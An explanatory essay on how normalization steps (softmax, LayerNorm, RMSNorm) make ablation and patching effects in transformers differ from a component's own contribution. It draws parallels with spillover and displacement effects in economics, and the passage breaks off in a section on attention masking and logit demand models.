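# Normalization spillovers in transformers and the errors they cause in single-component effects

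## What does changing one component of a transformer measure?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a stack of similar layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, often investigate a transformer by changing one of its parts. For example, they remove an attention head, run the model again on the same text, and take the change in output as that head's effect.

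The parts of a transformer affect one another through normalization steps, which rescale a set of numbers to have a fixed total or a fixed overall size. After such a step, what one part contributes depends on how large the others are, so removing one head can change what the remaining heads contribute. This change is called a spillover. Economists see similar spillovers in programs that help their participants partly at the expense of non-participants. Such programs violate the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which requires, among other things, that one person's outcome not depend on who else gets the treatment.

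### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes an output and adds it to the vector.

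The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Anything that adds its output to the stream is a component, a usage that follows Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, who for simplicity also count the initial token vector. If $C_k$ is the output of component $k$ at some position, the final residual stream at that position is

$$r = \sum_k C_k .$$

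GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Apart from constant bias terms, its final stream at any position is exactly the sum of 157 terms: the outputs of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, plus the initial vector. The terms still depend on each other, because each component computes its output from the stream that earlier components have built up.

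Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the stream at $i$ and a key vector from the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$; later positions are out of reach. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The head also computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position, which carries the content that it can copy from there, and its output is the weighted sum

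$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $v_j$ already includes the head's output matrix. A head "attends to" position $j$ when it gives $j$ a large weight. The scores determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats these as two separate circuits within the head.

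An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original size.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Interpretability studies often measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that this is the natural unit for transformers, with the qualification that their argument holds "up to layer norm". A component adds a vector to the stream, which moves the logit difference by an absolute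 amount. Its effect on a probability depends on the starting point. Two extra units on a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

### The two normalizations

The softmax over a head's scores is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

Softmax converts any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

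LayerNorm acts on a single vector $x$ with $d$ entries:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \mu)^2} .$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies entry by entry ($\odot$) by a learned gain $\gamma$, and adds a learned bias $\beta$. Before the gain and bias, the output always has length $\sqrt{d}$.

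RMSNorm is a simpler substitute that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed to save computation. The Llama models use it. It drops the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2} .$$

RMSNorm also fixes the length at $\sqrt{d}$, but without centering the vector first. It maps both (3, 4) and (30, 40) to roughly (0.85, 1.13), preserving their shared direction but removing the difference in length.

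The length is fixed only until the gain is applied. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gain turns the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid by stretching some axes more than others. This makes little practical difference here because researchers can absorb the gain into the next weight matrix, which leaves a division by one number. This number is called the normalization factor, and it is $\sigma$ for LayerNorm and the RMS for RMSNorm. It is proportional to the length of the residual stream (after centering, for LayerNorm).

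Modern transformers normalize the stream before each attention block, before each MLP layer, and once more before the unembedding. The last of these steps is the easiest to write down. With $S$ for the final normalization factor and $w_t$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $t$ (with centering and gain absorbed), the logit of $t$ is, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{1}{S} \sum_k w_t \cdot C_k .$$

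The numerator splits neatly into one term per component. The denominator does not split, because $S$ depends on the whole sum.

Accounts of transformers often leave out the effect of normalization. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) omit normalization from their equations for simplicity, on the ground that for a fixed input it does little more than rescale by one number. That is a fair description of a single run without intervention. However, an intervention changes the vector that enters the normalization, which can change that number.

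### Ablation, patching and two kinds of effect

Ablation measures a component's effect by replacing its output with something uninformative. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and records the output, such as a logit difference. The experimenter then runs the same prompt again, but replaces the chosen component's output with the zero vector, its average output over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). The rest of the run proceeds as usual, with every later layer computing from the altered residual stream. The measured effect is the change in output between the two runs, and it can depend on which replacement the experimenter picks.

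Activation patching uses a replacement chosen for contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write a second prompt that differs only in the respect under study, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the component's output.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
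4. Run the Colosseum prompt again, overwrite the component's output with the saved one, and see how far the logits have moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".

A full experiment repeats this for every component of interest. The gain over ablation is precision. A component's output may carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation destroys all of it together. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the two landmarks. (If one prompt counts as the clean case and the other as the corrupted one, patching can go in either direction, and the two directions, noising and denoising, answer different questions.)

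Both procedures let everything after the intervention respond. In the vocabulary of causal inference, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply to language models, they measure a total effect. Let $y$ be the output in the original run, $C$ the component, $c'$ its replacement value, and $M$ all the other variables between input and output, with original values $m$. Then

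$$\text{total effect} = y\,(C = c') - y, \qquad \text{direct effect} = y\,(C = c',\, M = m) - y .$$

The direct effect is the change that would occur if the new value reached the output while every other component, and the normalization factor, kept its original value. Because the final stream is a sum, computing it takes no second run. The amount that component $k$ adds to the logit of token $t$ along the direct route is

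$$D_k = \frac{w_t \cdot C_k}{S},$$

with $S$ taken from the unmodified run. Replacing the output with zero, and changing nothing else, would lower the logit by exactly $D_k$. Many papers, Rushing and Nanda's among them, call $D_k$ itself the component's direct effect.

A head can have a large total effect but almost no direct effect if it mainly supplies information to later heads. A component's direct effect can also be larger than its total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures on multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers computed the direct effect of every head and MLP layer on the letter of the correct answer, kept the 45 components that together made up 80 percent of the positive direct effect, and then patched each one in turn. The total effects followed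 the direct effects only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect suggested, because later heads depend on its output. The two components with the largest direct effects had clearly smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. One possible explanation they listed was that they had held the normalization factor fixed when calculating direct effects. They had found that patching a single component usually changes the final factor very little, since the last layers dominate it, but they warned that the approximation may fail when an experimenter zeroes components in those layers.

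### The indirect-object task

A large share of the evidence on these questions comes from one task in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject, who appears twice. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with existing literature.

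GPT-2 small does well on this task. Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the logit difference between the indirect object and the subject averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to 26 attention heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Heads in the earlier layers detect the repetition. Four other types of head act at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero.

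| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John"; their output steers the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, which raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the Name Movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
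| Backup Name Mover | eight heads | Do not normally move "Mary" to the output, but do so when the Name Movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers with path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the replacement affect the logits only along paths that avoid other attention heads. MLP layers on those paths could still change their outputs, so this "direct" effect is somewhat broader than the one McGrath and colleagues define. Three heads had strongly positive effects. A further test supported the idea that these heads copy names. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector straight through the matrices that determine what one of the heads writes, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

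They then mean-ablated all three Name Movers at once to see whether they had missed any heads that do the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. After the ablation, other heads began writing the correct name to the output, and they called the eight most influential of these the Backup Name Movers. The ablation result alone would have made it look as if the Name Movers barely matter.

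### A single ablation and a component's own contribution

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds the same pattern on the same task and model, where the intact logit difference is 2.57. Removing the three Name Movers together lowers it by 0.28. Removing the Name Movers and the eight backups one at a time gives drops that add up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice that sum. The effects are almost additive for a random set of heads of the same size, so single ablations are not always misleading. They mislead when components compensate for each other, and the result of one ablation doesn't show whether they do.

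*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds a similar gap with a different method. It predicts the loss from removing components by adding up their direct contributions, then removes them and measures the actual loss. The remaining components recover about half of the predicted loss. The paper also notes that removing components shrinks the residual stream, whose size the final normalization divides by.

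Researchers still commonly rank components by single ablations. For example, *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) mean-ablates one head or MLP layer at a time and ranks them by how much a creativity score drops. Researchers often describe the other components in such experiments as fixed, but they usually mean only that they intervene on nothing else. Later components still compute their outputs from the changed residual stream, and the normalization factors still adjust to it.

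The formula for the logit makes it possible to state exactly what a single ablation measures. Write $D_k$ for component $k$'s direct contribution in the original run and $D'_k$ for the same quantity in the ablated run, each calculated with that run's own normalization factor. If the experimenter sets component $c$ to zero, then

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_t = -D_c + \sum_{k \neq c} \left( D'_k - D_k \right).$$

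The first term is the component's own direct contribution, and the sum is the spillover onto all the others. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, while ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The other components must then have contributed 0.3 more than before, which the literature calls self-repair. A later head or MLP layer may produce a different output, so that $C_k$ changes. Or every output may stay the same while $S$ shrinks, which scales up every remaining contribution. Researchers usually read the effect of an ablation as the contribution of the removed component, which assumes that the sum is zero.

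## What has economics learned about treatments that spill over?

SUTVA is easiest to state in symbols. In an experiment on $n$ people, let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ gets the treatment and 0 if not, and let $Y_i$ be that person's outcome, such as whether they have a job. In principle the outcome can depend on everyone's treatment:

$$Y_i = Y_i(z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n).$$

Each person then has $2^n$ potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning the treatment. For 200 people, that number has 61 digits. SUTVA reduces each person's potential outcomes to two, $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$, and the effect of the treatment on person $i$ is the difference between them.

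SUTVA has two parts. The first is no interference, which the statistician David Cox stated in 1958 and which means that one unit's outcome must not depend on which treatments the other units receive. The second is that the treatment must have no hidden versions. Donald Rubin combined the two under one name in 1980. His 1986 definition, which NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* quotes, requires that a person's outcome under a given treatment be the same "no matter what mechanism is used to assign" it and whatever treatments other people receive.

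Real programs can break both requirements at once. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) evaluated a French program that paid private agencies to coach unemployed graduates. For-profit firms ran it in six regions and nonprofit organizations in four, and the firms seemed to place more people, so "coaching" came in at least two versions. There was also interference, because the coached graduates competed for jobs with the uncoached ones.

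### A fixed number of jobs

An invented example shows how interference affects a simple comparison. Suppose 200 job seekers compete for 100 vacancies. Each has a "pull" on employers of 1, and jobs go to people in proportion to their pull, so everyone has a 50 percent chance of getting one. A program then coaches half of them, which doubles their pull to 2. The total pull rises from 200 to 300, and the coached hold 200 of it, so they get two thirds of the jobs. As a result, 66.7 percent of the coached find work, compared with 33.3 percent of the uncoached.

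An evaluator who compares the two groups finds an effect of 33.3 percentage points. But 100 people have jobs, as many as before. Half of the gap is a gain to the coached, whose chances of having a job rose from 50 to 66.7 percent, and the other half is a loss to the uncoached through what economists call displacement.

The result depends on how many people the program coaches:

| Share coached | Coached who find work | Uncoached who find work | Gap | Total employed |
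|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50.0% | – | 100 |
| 25% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 points | 100 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 points | 100 |
| 75% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 28.6 points | 100 |
| 100% | 50.0% | – | – | 100 |

The program looks successful whenever coached people can be compared with uncoached people, even though it creates no jobs. The comparison is misleading because the program also changes the uncoached people's chances of finding work. Randomly choosing whom to coach doesn't fix this, because randomization only addresses differences the groups had beforehand.

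Spillovers can matter even when the program is tiny. If it coaches a single person, the total pull is 201. That person's chance rises to 99.5 percent, and each of the other 199 drops from 50 to 49.75 percent. No survey would detect a loss of a quarter of a point, but the 199 losses add up to 49.5 points, as much as the coached person gains. Spillovers that are small per unit can therefore be large in total, which matters in a model like GPT-2 small, where removing one component leaves 156 others to respond.

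### Four effects and a design that separates them

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran introduced the standard terms for such cases in 2008, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates them for vaccines, which also protect people who don't get them. Let $\bar Y(1; p)$ be the average outcome of treated people in a group where a share $p$ gets the treatment, $\bar Y(0; p)$ the average for its untreated people, and $\bar Y(p)$ the average for everyone in it. The four effects in the job example, with an untreated group as the baseline, are as follows.

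| Effect | Definition | Value when half are coached |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $\bar Y(1; p) - \bar Y(0; p)$ | +33.3 points |
| Indirect | $\bar Y(0; p) - \bar Y(0; 0)$ | −16.7 points |
| Total | $\bar Y(1; p) - \bar Y(0; 0)$ | +16.7 points |
| Overall | $\bar Y(p) - \bar Y(0)$ | 0 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect is what matters to a government deciding whether to run the program.

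"Direct effect" and "total effect" have different meanings in interpretability. There, a component's direct effect is the effect of its output on the logits when all later components are held fixed. Hudgens and Halloran's direct effect compares treated and untreated people after spillovers have reached both, without holding anything fixed in that sense. From here on, both terms have their interpretability meanings unless attributed to Hudgens and Halloran.

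*Interpretation of the individual effect under treatment spillover* notes that some researchers doubt whether Hudgens and Halloran's direct effect always has a causal interpretation. In the job example, it nearly has one. If one uncoached person in the half-coached town switched to being coached, the total pull would rise from 300 to 301 and that person's chance of a job from 33.3 to 66.4 percent, a gain close to the direct effect of 33.3 points. The direct effect is therefore useful to a job seeker deciding whether to join the existing program, but it would badly mislead a minister who wants to know how many jobs the program creates.

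Measuring all four effects takes two stages of randomization. The experimenter divides the population into groups, such as towns, and randomly assigns each group a share of people to treat, then randomly chooses which people in each group to treat. Comparing treated and untreated people within a group gives the direct effect, and comparing untreated people across groups gives the indirect effect. The design assumes that people in different groups don't affect one another, which is called partial interference. The textbook chapter *Interference and Spillover Effects* covers the economists' version, called randomized saturation experiments, and includes the French study as an example.

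### Displacement in French job counseling

Crépon and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013) ran this design in the areas served by 235 public employment offices. They grouped the areas into 47 sets of five similar ones and, within each set, randomly assigned the five areas treatment shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The target population was people under 30 with at least a two-year degree who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. In each area, the researchers randomly selected the assigned share of this population, and a private agency offered those people coaching.

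The main analysis covers 11,806 people who didn't report having a job at the start. About 43 percent of those with an offer took it up. The outcome was having a stable job eight months later, defined as a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months. Within the program areas, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without an offer. But people without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no program. People with an offer were therefore only 0.3 points more likely to have a stable job than they would have been without the program in their area, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

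The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level. If displacement caused it, the loss should grow with the share of people coached. The estimates rise from 1.2 points in the 25 percent areas to 2.6 in the 50 percent areas and 3.9 in the 75 percent areas, but they are so imprecise that Crépon and colleagues could not rule out equal losses at every share. One reason is that eligible graduates made up only about 19 percent of young job seekers, so going from a 25 to a 75 percent area changed the share of a person's young competitors with an offer by less than ten points.

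The evidence is firmer where jobs were scarce. Among people looking for work in high-unemployment areas after the 2008 recession began, those without an offer lost 7.7 points, compared with 0.9 elsewhere. Men without an offer also lost more than women, 4.3 points compared with 1.0, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

Crépon and colleagues roughly calculated the jobs gained and lost, and the result depends heavily on the comparison. Per 1,000 participants, they estimate 57 extra stable jobs when comparing people within program areas, but only 36 when comparing with areas that had no program. For every 1,000 participants, there were also about 2,300 nonparticipants in the same areas, of whom an estimated 48 lost out on a job. The researchers warn against reading this as a net loss of 12 jobs, because the margin of error easily includes zero. They conclude more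 cautiously that they can't reject the possibility that the program created no jobs. After a year, even the advantage of people offered the program had disappeared.

Crépon and colleagues explain the displacement with a model in which each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the last, so firms don't create a new job for every additional applicant. If the number of jobs could not change at all, as in the example of the 100 vacancies, participants' gains would exactly equal nonparticipants' losses. They call this case a "pure rat-race". Standard models are at the other extreme, where firms open enough new jobs to match the improved searching and nobody is displaced. How much a treatment spills over thus depends on how rigid the shared total is. They report that earlier studies of job programs had mixed results. One on British youth found no significant effect on untreated people,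 while one in Denmark found hints of substantial harm.

### When prices carry the spillover

People can also affect each other without competing for the same vacancy, because a large program changes wages. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 increase in the college tuition subsidy, using a model of the US economy fitted to data from the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3 percent when wages were held fixed (partial equilibrium), but by 0.46 percent when wages could adjust (general equilibrium). More graduates push down graduates' wages, and students who foresee this have less reason to enroll.

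These numbers come from a model and depend on how well students predict wages. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that students didn't look ahead, the short-run increase was much closer to the fixed-wage estimate. But their criticism of the field doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Economists had evaluated policies that reach a whole country like drug trials, in which one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient.

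In the same model, the spillover helps some bystanders and hurts others. A much larger subsidy of $5,000 lowers the lifetime earnings of people who would attend college anyway by about $7,700, before counting the extra taxes that pay for it. People who never attend gain about $9,500 before those taxes, because workers without a degree become scarcer, but the taxes cancel this gain almost exactly. Heckman and colleagues point out that neither group can serve as a neutral benchmark, since the policy changed both groups' wages.

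The size of the intervention also matters. For a person who is just undecided about college, attending raises log earnings by 0.259 whether or not wages adjust, as long as there are few such people. The average effect for the whole population is 0.281 at fixed wages. Changing only the assumption about what everyone else does, by comparing a world where everyone attends college with one where no one does, raises this average to 1.801.

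The same problem arises in online marketplaces, where companies run thousands of experiments. In *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems*, Blake and Coey (2014) analyzed an email marketing campaign at eBay. The company sent the emails to some users and withheld them from others, but both groups shopped in the same marketplace. When an email recipient bought an item, users in the control group could no longer buy it. Blake and Coey called this test-control interference and concluded that a simple comparison of the two groups exaggerates how well the emails worked.

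*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) estimates the distortion at Airbnb by comparing two experimental designs. One randomizes units individually, and the other randomizes whole clusters of similar units, so that close competitors get the same treatment. The paper estimates that interference accounted for 32.6 percent of the effect found by the individual design. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the bias in such experiments to limited inventory, which works much like the limited vacancies in the job example.

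Researchers increasingly estimate spillovers. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, endorses Spiegelman's view that valid causal inference mostly doesn't need SUTVA. According to the post, serious applied researchers used to try to show that there was no spillover, but now they model it directly.

### Components as units

A transformer fits this framework if its components are the units and ablation is the treatment. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the experimenter has replaced the output of component $k$ and 0 if not, and collect these in a vector $a$. The contribution of component $k$ to the logit of token $t$ is then a function of the whole vector, and the logit is the sum of the contributions, up to a constant:

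$$Y_k(a) = \frac{w_t \cdot C_k(a)}{S(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}_t(a) = \sum_k Y_k(a).$$

If SUTVA held, $Y_k$ would depend on $a_k$ alone. Setting component $c$ to zero would then lower the logit by exactly that component's direct contribution $D_c$, and setting several components to zero would lower it by the sum of their direct contributions. SUTVA can fail through the numerator, the denominator, or both.

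Treating components as units is an analogy, because Cox and Rubin were thinking of units such as patients or plots of land. Interpretability has its own causal language. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the usual view, in which the model is a causal graph from input to output and each component is a mediator, a node that passes influence along. On this view, it is not a problem that later components respond to an ablation, because that is how causes travel through the graph. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) represents an ablation study with just three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for the ablated part. The other components don't appear, so their contributions are not an issue. The language of units and spillovers becomes useful when a researcher wants to divide the output among components, for instance to rank them.

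The softmax in an attention head is the closest match to the economics because it follows the same formula as the job market. The units here are tokens within one head, not components. A token's attention weight is its pull, $e^{s}$, divided by the total pull of all tokens, so the weights always sum to one, just as the number of jobs was always 100. Doubling a token's pull means adding $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to its score $s$. Attention weights are exactly a rat race, whereas the French labor market was at most partly one. When an experimenter removes a token before the softmax, the remaining tokens gain its weight in proportion to the weights they already had. Economists who model consumer demand call this proportional substitution.

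But only the attention weights have a fixed total. Giving a job to a different person does not change the number of jobs, whereas moving attention to a different token can raise the logit, lower it, or leave it unchanged, because tokens contribute different content to the output.

Because LayerNorm fixes a length, even the direction of the spillover is uncertain. Suppose a residual stream has two entries and, for simplicity, uses RMSNorm. If one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5. Removing (3, 0) reduces the length to 4, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining component contributes 5/4 as much as before. If three components instead write (6, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 4), the stream is again (3, 4). Removing (−3, 0), which had been canceling part of (6, 0), changes the stream to (6, 4). Its length rises to about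 7.2, so both remaining components contribute only 0.69 times as much as before.

When a vector's length is fixed, removing one component can scale all the other contributions up or all of them down, whereas a fixed sum would force gains and losses to balance. The tuition model is a better guide here than the job market, because bystanders in that model could gain or lose depending on how their skills related to those of the new graduates.

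### Every counterfactual run is possible

An economist can never observe the same town at the same time with and without the program, so other people or towns must serve as the control. All the problems in the French study come from that substitution. An interpretability researcher, by contrast, can run the same model with and without the ablation. The unmodified run is a perfect control because nothing done in the ablated run can affect it.

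For one prompt and one replacement value, a single ablation therefore measures the total effect of that intervention exactly. Averaging over many prompts to learn about prompts in general introduces ordinary sampling error, but interference still adds no bias. The Columbia post, unlike Rubin, states the second half of SUTVA as the requirement that potential outcomes be deterministic, and it objects that real outcomes are not. A transformer's logits meet this requirement, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

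Partial interference also holds automatically in transformers, because an intervention in one run does not affect any other run. Crépon and colleagues had to assume that coaching in one area did not affect people in the next, and supported this with survey data showing that only 17 percent of eligible young people who found a job had moved to take it. A run also costs very little compared with a job program, so researchers can use experimental designs that would be too expensive for any labor economist.

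In Hudgens and Halloran's terms, an ablation comes closest to measuring an overall effect. The logit sums the contributions of all the components, so comparing it across two runs is like comparing total employment in a town with a job program and in the same town without it. Someone who evaluates the program and ignores displacement measures the gap between treated and untreated people and mistakes it for the overall effect. An interpretability researcher who runs an ablation measures something close to the overall effect, but may mistake it for something narrower.

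The requirement of no hidden versions is harder to apply to ablation, because each choice of replacement value is in effect a different version of the treatment. McGrath and colleagues write ablation in the standard notation for causal interventions, as a $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ operation that sets one group of activations to another. They drew their replacements from 15 alternative prompts, and each replacement gives an exact measurement of a slightly different effect.

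### Three ways to misread an ablation

Suppose head A adds 2 to a model's logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 3. Head B normally adds nothing, but it adds 2 whenever A is missing. Ablating A leaves the logit difference at 3, so the measured effect is zero. That number is correct, because the model does just as well on this prompt without A. It is an error only if someone uses it to answer a different question, such as how much A adds when it is present.

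The most common mistake is to take the measured effect of zero for A's own contribution. A was adding 2 to the logit difference in the unmodified run, and the effect is zero because B's gain offsets that loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes this as a timing problem, because an ablation score is measured after the network has partly repaired the damage. The score can therefore fall far below the importance that the same component gets from a method that leaves no room for repair. The paper also notes that ablating a head changes the output of the MLP in the same block, even if the MLP itself is not modified. The measured effect can still equal the component's own contribution if the spillovers cancel out.

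The effects of ablating components one at a time also need not add up to the effect of ablating them together. Ablating head A has no effect, and neither does ablating head B, but ablating both causes a drop of 2. A researcher who adds up the single effects would wrongly conclude that the two heads together do nothing. The Name Movers and their backups in GPT-2 small show a milder version of this, with single drops that add up to about half of the joint drop. According to *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that activation patching has the same problem. Its estimates include interactions between components, and ranking components one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on others.

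Additivity and freedom from spillover can each hold without the other. Suppose that two components contribute 2 and 1, and that either one, left alone, contributes 1.5. A shared normalization divisor can produce this if it shrinks by a third when the larger contributor is removed and grows by a third when the smaller one is. Each ablation then lowers the output by 1.5, and the two effects add up to the full 3, although neither equals the component's own contribution. Now suppose instead that two heads contribute 1 each, and that a backup adds 1 only if both are missing. Each single ablation correctly gives the head's own contribution, but the joint ablation lowers the output by 1, not 2. So even when single effects sum to the joint effect, they may not be the components' own contributions.

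Finally, a researcher may expect the effect to hold in other contexts, which can differ in the state of the other components, the prompt, or the replacement value. In the first example, ablating A has an effect of 0 while B is present and 2 once B is gone. Heckman and colleagues made this criticism of tuition research, which used enrollment responses to tuition differences between places to predict the effect of a national subsidy. Those estimates could be accurate for one student facing a lower price while everyone else's stayed the same, but they failed to predict the effect of a policy that changed everyone's price. Similarly, A's measured effect of zero fails to predict the effect of ablating A in a model that has already lost B.

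## What happens to the other tokens when one attention link is cut?

An attention head's weights at any position sum to one. A researcher who cuts the head's link to one token can either redistribute that token's weight among the other tokens or delete the token's contribution and leave the other weights unchanged. Researchers describe both methods as removing attention to the token, but their effects can be very different.

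### Score masking and value zeroing

Write $o = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$ for the output of one head at one position.

Score masking sets the score of token $j$ to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the token drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. It held a share $\alpha_j$ of the old denominator, so the new denominator is $1 - \alpha_j$ times the old one. The other tokens keep their numerators, and their weights become

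$$\alpha'_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{1 - \alpha_j}, \qquad k \neq j.$$

The new output $o'$ is the weighted average of the remaining values, and the change is

$$o' - o = \frac{o - \alpha_j v_j}{1 - \alpha_j} - o = \frac{\alpha_j\,(o - v_j)}{1 - \alpha_j}.$$

Masking the link to token $j$ moves the weight $\alpha_j$ from $v_j$ to $o'$, the weighted average of the other value vectors, which changes the output by $\alpha_j(o' - v_j)$. Value zeroing keeps every weight and replaces $v_j$ with the zero vector, which changes the output by $-\alpha_j v_j$. The difference between these changes, $\alpha_j o'$, is the spillover onto the other tokens.

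Masking therefore measures a token's contribution relative to the other tokens, while zeroing measures it relative to zero. If $v_j$ equals $o$, masking the token has no effect, however much weight it had, but zeroing it removes a share $\alpha_j$ of the output.

The factor $1/(1-\alpha_j)$ is close to 1 for most tokens but grows quickly as $\alpha_j$ approaches 1. It is 1.01 for a token with 1 percent of the weight, 2 at 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. For a group of tokens, $\alpha_j$ becomes the group's total weight. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) derives this version for models that process images, where a researcher may mask every image token at once. If 500 image tokens each have 0.1 percent of the weight, masking them all doubles the weight of every text token.

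A researcher can also weaken a link without cutting it. Adding $\log \eta$ to a score multiplies the weight by $\eta$ and then renormalizes the row. *Mask2Cause* (2026) shows this equivalence and points out that multiplying the weights after the softmax, without renormalizing, is a different operation. With $\eta = 0$, that second operation has the same effect on the head's output at that position as zeroing the token's value. (Zeroing the value itself goes further, because it affects every position that reads the token.)

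*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) multiplies the weights by a mask of zeros and ones, and its formula has no renormalization. Two recent papers mask scores instead. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) adds minus infinity to the scores of image tokens and notes that the remaining weights renormalize. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) sets selected scores to $-10^9$ and describes all other attention links as unchanged, but their weights grow even though their scores stay the same.

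### Market shares and the red bus

The same arithmetic applies to market shares in the logit model of consumer demand and produces proportional substitution. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a fixed positive number and that people choose it with a probability proportional to that number. The economist Daniel McFadden developed this idea into a standard statistical model in the 1970s. In this model, the ratio between two rivals' shares does not depend on what else is for sale, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

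The usual objection to the logit model involves commuters who split evenly among a car, a red bus and a blue bus. If the red bus stops running, the model predicts that half of all commuters will drive. In reality, nearly all the red bus riders would switch to the blue bus, so the share of drivers would stay close to a third.

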